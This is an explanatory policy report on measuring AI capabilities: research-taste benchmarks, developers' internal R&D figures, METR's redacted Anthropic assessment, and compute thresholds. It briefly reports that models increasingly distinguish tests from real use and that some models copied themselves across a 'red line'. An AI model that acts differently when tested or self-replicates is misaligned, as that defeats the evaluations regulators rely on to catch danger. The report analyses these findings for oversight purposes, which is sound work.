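The second Anthropic fellowship project directly tested judgement about research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and reported how confident they were. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences and high agreement. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would do so in 77%.

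With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a score of 60% is:

*1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.10*

That is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's underlying rate could be anywhere from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 70%. A model choosing at random would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. With ten such models, there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one did that well. The margin would be wider still if the same proposals appeared in several pairs, because the results would not be independent.

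A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so small differences around 50% mean very little. If a newer model took the same test and scored 46%, that would be little evidence that models were losing their judgement as they improved at other things. Only a score well below 40% would suggest that a model consistently prefers what researchers dislike. Cutting the margin of error to three points would take about 1,000 pairs.

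The gap between the models and the researchers is better supported, since the researchers' 77% is outside Fable 5's range. It may still be somewhat too large, because selecting pairs on which people agree raises the human score unless the researchers who provide the estimate had no part in the selection. The selection also removes the most contested choices. This is reasonable for a test that needs an answer key, but a funding agency would most want good judgement on the contested choices.

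### Other measures of research taste

Researchers often call this ability "research taste". Other tests define it differently, and some of them are much more favourable to AI.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a model experiments once someone has given it a problem. The model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them, so the model's own coding skill doesn't count. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computation is rated as having twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on this scale, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Sherburn compared it with the best human attempt on each of eight tasks, from a pool of 24 experts. A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as a human's.

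On this measure, the taste of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Sherburn used the models' final scores on the same benchmark instead, the acceleration disappeared, and performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout. This may be because extra computation brings smaller and smaller gains towards the end of a project. A model with a slightly better final score could then pass the expert's result much earlier and appear far more efficient. Both measures are defensible, so quoting the three-month figure as the speed at which AI judgement is improving means choosing one over the other.

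*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scholar had, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits the idea that AI is stronger once a person has defined the problem.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. The study gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

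| Test | What counts as good judgement | Where models did well | Where they did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Agreeing with experienced researchers | | Choosing between proposals |
| Sherburn | Matching an expert's result with less computation | Designing experiments | |
| Hall and Myers | Improving on a leading scholar's work | Designing studies | Choosing questions |
| Zhong and colleagues | Anticipating what researchers publish | Broad directions | Concrete approaches |

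Different definitions may explain much of the conflict. A model that proposed a better method than anyone used in 2026 could get no credit in Zhong and colleagues' test, because nobody had published the method, but would score well in Sherburn's test if the method worked. The studies also cover different fields, so they can't show whether "research taste" is one ability or several.

### Weak judgement or weak instruments?

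There is good reason to think models really are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR staff, METR's open-ended challenges and TASTE all revealed shortcomings in judgement, using quite different methods. The way companies train models is a plausible cause. Some mistakes are also obvious without statistics or a panel of experts, such as the poor judgement in GPT-6 Astra's botched pilot experiment at Epoch.

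The size of the weakness is much less certain. TASTE has 92 pairs, TasteVal has eight tasks, and METR has only a few judgement tasks. Tests scored by agreement with experts can't show that a model has become better than them. The results that suggest a weakness also come mostly from single attempts, while a person doing the same work would usually get comments from colleagues and try again.

Todd argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving at it slowly. He thinks AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that the usual training methods still work for these tasks but take longer. For example, in March 2026 GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. He accepts, though, that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly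 than other abilities.

Some of his evidence is weaker than this. He points to growing sales of books that are partly AI-generated, but people buy books for many reasons, and sales don't show whether a model can plan a research programme. His forecast for LMCA assumes that a trend of about three years will continue and that agreement with experts will remain a good measure as models approach expert level. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

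The evidence that AI models are better at coding than at judgement is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how wide the gap is or when it will close. An official deciding whether to let AI rank grant applications should not infer from a model's coding scores that it will rank them well, or treat a score near chance on 92 pairs as proof that it can't.

An agency could get better evidence from its own decisions. It could have a model and its usual reviewers rank the same applications separately, keep the model's ranking sealed, and fund projects as usual. A few years later, it could compare both rankings with the results. To learn anything about the applications reviewers would have rejected, it would also have to fund a few of those at random. The results would arrive long after newer models had replaced the one it tested, so the agency would need to keep the applications private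 and give them to each new model.

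## What developers know from inside, and what outsiders are shown

An agency that compares a model's rankings with those of its own reviewers will wait years for the results. AI companies already have similar evidence, because their staff give models real work every day and see how it turns out, often months before the public can use those models. Governments mostly see test scores and whatever else the companies decide to publish.

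The best-documented case is AI research, which depends on context and judgement as well as coding. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released figures on how much of this research their models do. Governments have a direct interest in knowing this, because if AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than officials expect.

### How OpenAI counts a finished task

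OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, describes how the company's research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the median user in the research organisation was spending more than $600 a day on agents at public prices. Together, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

Running time is a poor measure of results, so OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. This probably excluded much of the work that depends on judgement, since it is easier to tell whether an agent fixed a bug than whether it recommended the right experiment.

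The time estimates are another weak point, because OpenAI doesn't report timing people on the same tasks. If its estimates are no more accurate than METR's, a "three-hour" task could easily take a person 45 minutes or 12 hours.

In the six months before the September post, researchers also stepped in to help the agents at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting only unassisted successes would therefore cut the success rate on these tasks by more than half.

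OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (18 November 2026) used the stricter count. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results.

| Time a person would need | Unassisted success, March | Unassisted success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks had changed over the period, so some of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. This effect could be large. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and checks rose from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47%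 even if the agents did not improve.

The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI noted in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI could separate the two effects by saving a sample of the March tasks and giving them to each new model.

### What only the company could notice

Some of OpenAI's most informative evidence comes from changes in how its researchers get help, rather than from success rates. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. These changes are good evidence of contextual capability because the agents are solving problems in OpenAI's own infrastructure, which no public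 benchmark could include.

The evidence about judgement is harder to interpret. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total in August. Agents may be poor at planning, or researchers may prefer to do it themselves. A plan also takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, so a count of output would understate the importance of planning.

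In interviews for the November post, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI asked them about a sample of ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, and they credited those ideas to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Only someone inside the company could trace an idea from the conversation where it arose to a model that worked. But the researchers relied on memory, and OpenAI chose which ideas to ask about.

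Internal records also showed the effect of a safety restriction. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training runs OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers offset about 85% of that fall by allocating more to other models. A regulator that wanted to slow AI research by restricting one model would need this information, which OpenAI chose to publish a month later.

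### Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the work

According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, with people supervising. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

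The index weights each task by how long a person would need to do it. If a team had forty one-hour tasks and two thirty-hour tasks, and Claude led all the short ones and neither of the long ones, Claude would have led 95% of the tasks but only 40% of the work. The weighting stops a large number of trivial jobs from dominating the figure, but it makes the result depend heavily on the time estimates for a few long tasks.

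Claude produced some of the ratings behind the index. A model might overrate work by a similar model, or miss that an engineer's remark rescued the project. If the same rater made the same kind of error throughout, the growth since February would be more reliable than the 26%. But if Anthropic changed the rater, that change could account for part of the growth. Engineers could check by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

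Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they do not show which company's models are better. OpenAI's figure is a success rate for delegated tasks of a certain length, whereas Anthropic's is a share of all its research and development, including work nobody delegated. An agent could succeed at 90% of the tasks it received and still lead only 5% of a company's research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

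An outside evaluator can check whether a company's own account is fair. METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

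*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received more access than it had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try those models. Anthropic also told METR when each model had become available to most employees, so METR could use the same timeline for the public models and a model that Anthropic never released.

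METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
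| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. The second row gives a better idea of the total uncertainty, because METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on these tasks but more slowly at choosing research directions.

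METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

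Staff felt a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, and its trial with software developers is one reason to be wary of them. But even if the figure were right, the company wouldn't progress 12 times faster. If half of a project's time goes on a researcher's own work and half on waiting for training runs, making the first half 12 times faster makes the whole project only 1.85 times faster.

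The eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code raises a similar puzzle. Kwa reasons that if other work is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how much faster coding can raise code output. If coding took half of the researchers' time, even instant coding could at most double output. So either AI has sped up the rest of the work too, or researchers now write more code for each useful result. In an interview that supports the second explanation at least in part, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now try far more ideas.

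### What Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

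Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. This deserves some weight, since anyone who worries about the speed of AI research should hesitate to publish advice on accelerating it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell which ones serve which purpose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

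Redaction can be lighter. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it notes. Evidence about how to speed up research may be more valuable to competitors than evidence about misbehaving agents.

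Brinsa gives an example of what private access added. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

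The difference matters because a doubling is part of a safety threshold described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

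That reading is reasonable, but the answer depends on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate. If that rate was 20% above the average for METR's period, METR's figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers. In both cases, an outside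 reviewer with inside access found weaknesses that a test score would not have revealed.

### Do benchmarks overstate real work tens of times over?

Naam thinks the companies' data undermine the best-known forecasts of AI progress. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a predicted time horizon and compares it with the horizon when the company's own staff use the model. This gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google at 80% success. For the strongest models available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

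Naam responds to three objections: that the index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some delegated tasks may be impossible.

The doubt about the index applies most to the 26.7-hour figure, which is well beyond the length at which METR trusted its own measurements in the spring. The ratios of 33 and 41 are more reliable because they correspond to benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours. The objection about Anthropic doesn't apply to them either, because they compare each company's figure with a prediction for its own models.

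Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. METR designs its tasks so that someone can complete them, but a researcher may ask an agent to rescue an idea that can't work. If a share *q* of the delegated tasks is impossible, an agent has to succeed at well over 80% of the others to average 80%. With METR's curve, the measured 80% horizon then shrinks by this factor:

*reduction = (0.2 ÷ (0.2 − q))^(1/β)*

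The table uses a steepness β of 0.6, roughly the value for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Reduction in the 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times |
| 15% | 10 times |
| 17.5% | 32 times |

If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. A share of impossible tasks below 20% could therefore produce almost all of Naam's ratio for OpenAI. A classifier that wrongly marked the same share of successes as failures would have the same effect. The ratio is therefore fragile, but it may still be correct, because nobody outside the companies knows how common either problem is.

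The two horizons may also be based on different people's working times. METR counts the time a newcomer would need. If the companies' estimates refer to researchers who know the code, the gap METR found between contractors and maintainers could alone explain a 5- to 18-fold difference between the horizons.

Naam's choice of 80% success also makes the gap look larger. If we fit METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates, placing each group of tasks at the geometric mean of its limits, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May was at least 16 hours, about seven times the October figure. The fit is rough because it has only two points for each month and is also affected by changing delegation. It implies that the horizon doubles about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest update.

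Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had predicted. A fixed share of impossible tasks, or a constant difference between newcomers and insiders, would not explain the slow growth, because either would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Researchers may have delegated harder work as the agents improved, or the agents' gains on benchmarks may not have made them much more reliable at real work.

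The 16-hour and 12-minute figures measure such different things that their ratio doesn't show how far benchmarks exaggerate. But Naam is right about how people misuse the benchmark figure. An official who takes a 16-hour horizon to mean that a ministry can give an AI agent two days of its work will probably be disappointed. Treating 12 minutes as the technology's limit would underestimate it, though, since the same agents complete many tasks that would take a person hours.

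### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful. Evaluators with access to the same models can still disagree. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, reports that researchers at Fudan University found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had.

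The kinds of access differ in what they can reveal about judgement and context.

| Form of access | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work from an unreleased model | Whether the work is correct | Who chose the problem, and how often the model failed |
| A trial of an unreleased model | How it handles cases the evaluator knows well | The company's records, staff and routines |
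| Interviews with staff | Which decisions people won't delegate, and why | Reliable quantities |
| Records of delegated tasks | How often people corrected the model or discarded its work | Work that nobody delegated |
| Employee-like access for months | Whether colleagues act on the model's advice, and what happens when they do | What the team would have done without AI |

Mathematics is the easiest case for outsiders to assess, because they can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. On 6 October, OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI. Outsiders cannot check a recommendation to abandon a research project in the same way. To evaluate one, they need to know what information the model had at the time, what people decided and how the project ended.

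Employee-like access would give outside evaluators most of what developers know from inside. An evaluator with an employee's accounts could read the discussion before a decision, watch a researcher reject an agent's plan, and ask the researcher why. After a few months, the evaluator might also recognise the team's unwritten standards. But someone who works alongside a team may come to share its assumptions, and a company can decline to invite a critical evaluator back.

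Starting with records of delegated tasks would be cheaper. An evaluator could draw 200 sessions at random, including abandoned ones, and have independent researchers decide whether each task was possible and whether the agent completed it. If 10% proved impossible, the margin of error would be about plus or minus four percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether impossible tasks explain a small or large part of Naam's ratio. The company could keep the sessions confidential and publish only the totals.

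However, the evaluator has to choose the sample. If the company selects the sessions, even honest staff may pick ones that are easy to explain, which are likely to have clear goals and results. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions at Anthropic, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

### Governments without a leading developer

Most governments don't host a leading AI company and have little power to demand this kind of access. Bello argues that they can't see the internal models, and that the companies themselves set the thresholds meant to trigger extra precautions. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that one of its new models met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "under a very literal reading", though it didn't think the model posed the risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. The old wording may well have been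 poor, but a foreign government couldn't check whether the new wording was better or only more convenient for Anthropic.

These governments can still test released models, and their staff can learn how the models perform in their ministries, but that evidence arrives late. By the time a foreign ministry can open an account, the company may have used the model for months to build its successor. A company may also never release a model that it uses internally.

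Bello proposes that Canada and the European Union jointly demand visibility. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that could convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution would need agreed thresholds and some way of learning that a company had reached one.

As a modest first step, governments could ask companies for the date each new model became available to most of their staff. METR found these dates useful at Anthropic, and they reveal little about how a company trains its models. A government that received them promptly would know how far its tests lagged behind the models a company was already using, even if it could not yet tell what those models could do.

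## How uncertain measurements affect policy decisions

Governments have to decide which AI systems to restrict before anyone knows exactly what those systems can do. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but people may suffer serious harm while a government waits for conclusive data.

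Better tests make the dilemma less severe, and sometimes they reverse the right decision about a model. A simple calculation shows how.

### How a better test can reverse a decision

A regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The regulator's test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. The table compares a weak version of the test, which detects 60% of dangerous models, with a strong version that detects 95%. The comparison covers 1,000 hypothetical models like this one, of which 200 are dangerous.

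| Result | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged | 120 | 190 |
| Dangerous, not flagged | 80 | 10 |
| Safe, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Safe, not flagged | 720 | 720 |
| **Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous** | **80 ÷ 800 = 10%** | **10 ÷ 730 ≈ 1.4%** |

Whether 10% is too high depends on the costs. Say that missing a dangerous model costs 20 times as much as needlessly restricting a safe one. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the regulator should restrict it when:

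*20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)*

This is true when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The regulator should therefore restrict the model after a negative result from the weak test, but not after a negative result from the strong one.

Relying on the weak test would be worse than restricting every model without testing. If one unit is the cost of one needless restriction, restricting all 1,000 models would cost 800 units. Restricting only the models flagged by the weak test would cost 1,680 units, with 80 for needless restrictions and 1,600 for the 80 dangerous models the test missed. With the strong test, the total falls to 280. This saves 520 units compared with restricting every model, so the strong test is worth buying if testing each model costs no more than about half as much as one needless restriction. At these costs, a test has to detect at least 82% of dangerous models before a negative result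 justifies leaving a model unrestricted.

Two officials can accept the same test result and still reasonably disagree. One who began with a 5% estimate would put the risk at 2.3% after a negative result from the weak test, and would not restrict the model. Another might think a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless restriction, a judgment that better tests can't settle. That official would restrict the model at any risk above about 1%, and so would restrict it even after a negative result from the strong test.

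The detection rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation. To measure it, testers would need models they already knew were dangerous, and they have none for most of the worst capabilities. They can at least calculate a study's chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The Active Site laboratory trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could lower the detection rate by an unknown amount. A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons. Two independent tests that each detect 60% of dangerous models would together miss 16%, but two tests that miss the same models would still miss 40%.

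Regulators also have cheaper options than a full restriction. If a filter on dangerous requests prevented the same harm at a tenth of the cost, regulators should require it whenever the risk was above about 0.5%. A negative result from the strong test, which leaves a risk of 1.4%, would justify lifting the restriction but keeping the filter.

### When a developer can't rule out a risk

In 2025, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

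In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explained that the company had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer clearly do so. In July, OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" capability to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. According to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

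Both decisions make sense if the safeguards have few drawbacks. Anthropic's were mainly filters for a narrow range of weapons questions and stronger protection against theft of the model, so most users would have lost little even if Opus 4 was harmless.

A regulator can't tell from "we cannot rule it out" how large the risk is, and "we found no significant effect" can describe the same result. Either statement would have been true of the Active Site trial, whose results were compatible both with models cutting novices' success by three quarters and with models more than doubling it. A cautious company might choose the first wording, while one that wanted to release a model without safeguards might choose the second. Whichever wording a company uses, a regulator can ask how large an effect the test would probably have detected.

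A company's statement that it can't rule out a risk becomes less informative over time. Once models outscore experts on the company's question sets, the same statement applies to every later model, however much those models differ. Because the decision starts with the company's own doubts, a company with poor tests may also never find a reason to doubt that its model is safe.

### What compute thresholds miss

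Some laws rely at first on a *compute threshold*, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than on capability tests. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

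A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, using a standard approximation:

*training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on a fifth more text would put it over the threshold but would hardly change its abilities.

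The main advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before a model exists, and the model can't lower its compute figure by deliberately failing a test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, but they don't treat compute as a measure of risk in itself.

A training-compute threshold has to catch the right models even if it is only a first filter. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate how much computation the company's models need. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, relays his statement that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far less. These include models that advanced the state of the art.

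Some of the world's most capable models may therefore fall below the computation thresholds in California and New York. But McCandlish was describing single training runs, and California's law also counts computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model's legal total could be higher than his figure. Outsiders can't calculate that total. Europe's lower threshold would cover more of these models.

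Efficiency gains also change which models a fixed compute threshold covers. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed threshold would therefore miss more capable models over time, while growing budgets would push more harmless models over it, including some that were unremarkable by then.

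Measuring training computation also leaves out what happens after training. Bengio and colleagues report that more of the recent progress has come from techniques applied after initial training, including giving models more computing power while they work on an answer. A legislature can count the computation used in later rounds of training, as California does, but it can't know in advance how much a user will use on a single question.

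### A label without a measurement

A name can also influence policy even when no test supports it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that makes "super intelligence", or SI, the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

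*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order applies the new term to whatever US law already defines as AI. A system doesn't have to be especially capable to qualify. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it can include a spam filter. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work.

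The immediate legal effect is probably small, because existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The new term could still mislead readers of later documents. An official who sees a proposal for an "SI system" to process benefit claims may expect more than the product can do. And if the term covers every system, officials will need another term for the few that deserve special scrutiny. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. A definition based on capability would require tests to determine which systems meet it.

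### Old estimates in labour policy

Labour ministries want to know which jobs AI will change, and many rely on *exposure scores*, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could assist with. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed in this way, and that about 19% had at least half.

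Their middle estimate gives half weight to tasks that would need extra software built around the model:

*exposure = (tasks the model speeds up alone + ½ × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks*

If a model could speed up four of a claims officer's 20 tasks by itself and another eight with extra software, counting each of those eight as half a task gives a score of 40%. Leaving them out would give 20%, and counting them fully would give 60%. Much of that software didn't exist in 2023. As companies build it, the most suitable weight for those tasks rises, even though the officer's job hasn't changed.

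Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy analyses of who gains and who loses from AI still cite the 2023 exposure scores without engaging with newer methods. The old scores describe particular AI systems and one classification of occupations at one moment, and Lund and colleagues argue that these limits compound when analysts apply the scores to other times and places.

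Exposure scores may be too low because today's models can do tasks that the 2023 raters thought impossible, or too high because short task descriptions leave out delays such as waiting for a colleague's approval or a missing file. They also don't show what an employer will do with the time saved. If a model halves the time an office spends on each claim, the office could halve its staff or clear its backlog, and the exposure score would be the same in both cases.

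Lund and colleagues survey five newer groups of methods:

- measures that change over time or draw on benchmarks
- combinations of several scores
- more detailed accounts of tasks
- measures centred on workers
- data on adoption and use

Scores based on benchmarks and data on use don't remove the measurement gap. The scores have the same flaws as the benchmarks, and data on use can't show an ability that nobody has tried at work.

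A ministry that divides retraining money by the 2023 scores may send it to the wrong occupations. Lund and colleagues want policymakers to focus more on preparedness than on prediction. Wage insurance, for example, pays people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one part of the difference in wages. It would help displaced workers without requiring the government to guess their occupations years in advance.

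### How much stronger is "significantly" stronger?

The newest proposals for regulating AI companies depend even more directly on comparing capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation for the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause but wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a limit on how quickly AI can improve AI. His last principle, as Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI*, is a set of capability thresholds that would stop developers from training or deploying a model unless safety and security had improved to match.

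*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a proposed speed limit under which a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for each model that advances the frontier, though its researchers may still use the model for safety and security work.

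The phrase "significantly greater" needs a baseline. If a company had to compare each model only with the one before, it could avoid the waiting period by improving in small steps. After five new models, each 1.3 times as capable as the last, capability would have increased 3.7-fold. Comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period would prevent this.

A legal trigger based on AI capability needs a scale for measuring it. The time horizon is an obvious candidate, but METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were too imprecise to show how much stronger the newer model was. Any trigger based on those estimates would have invited a dispute.

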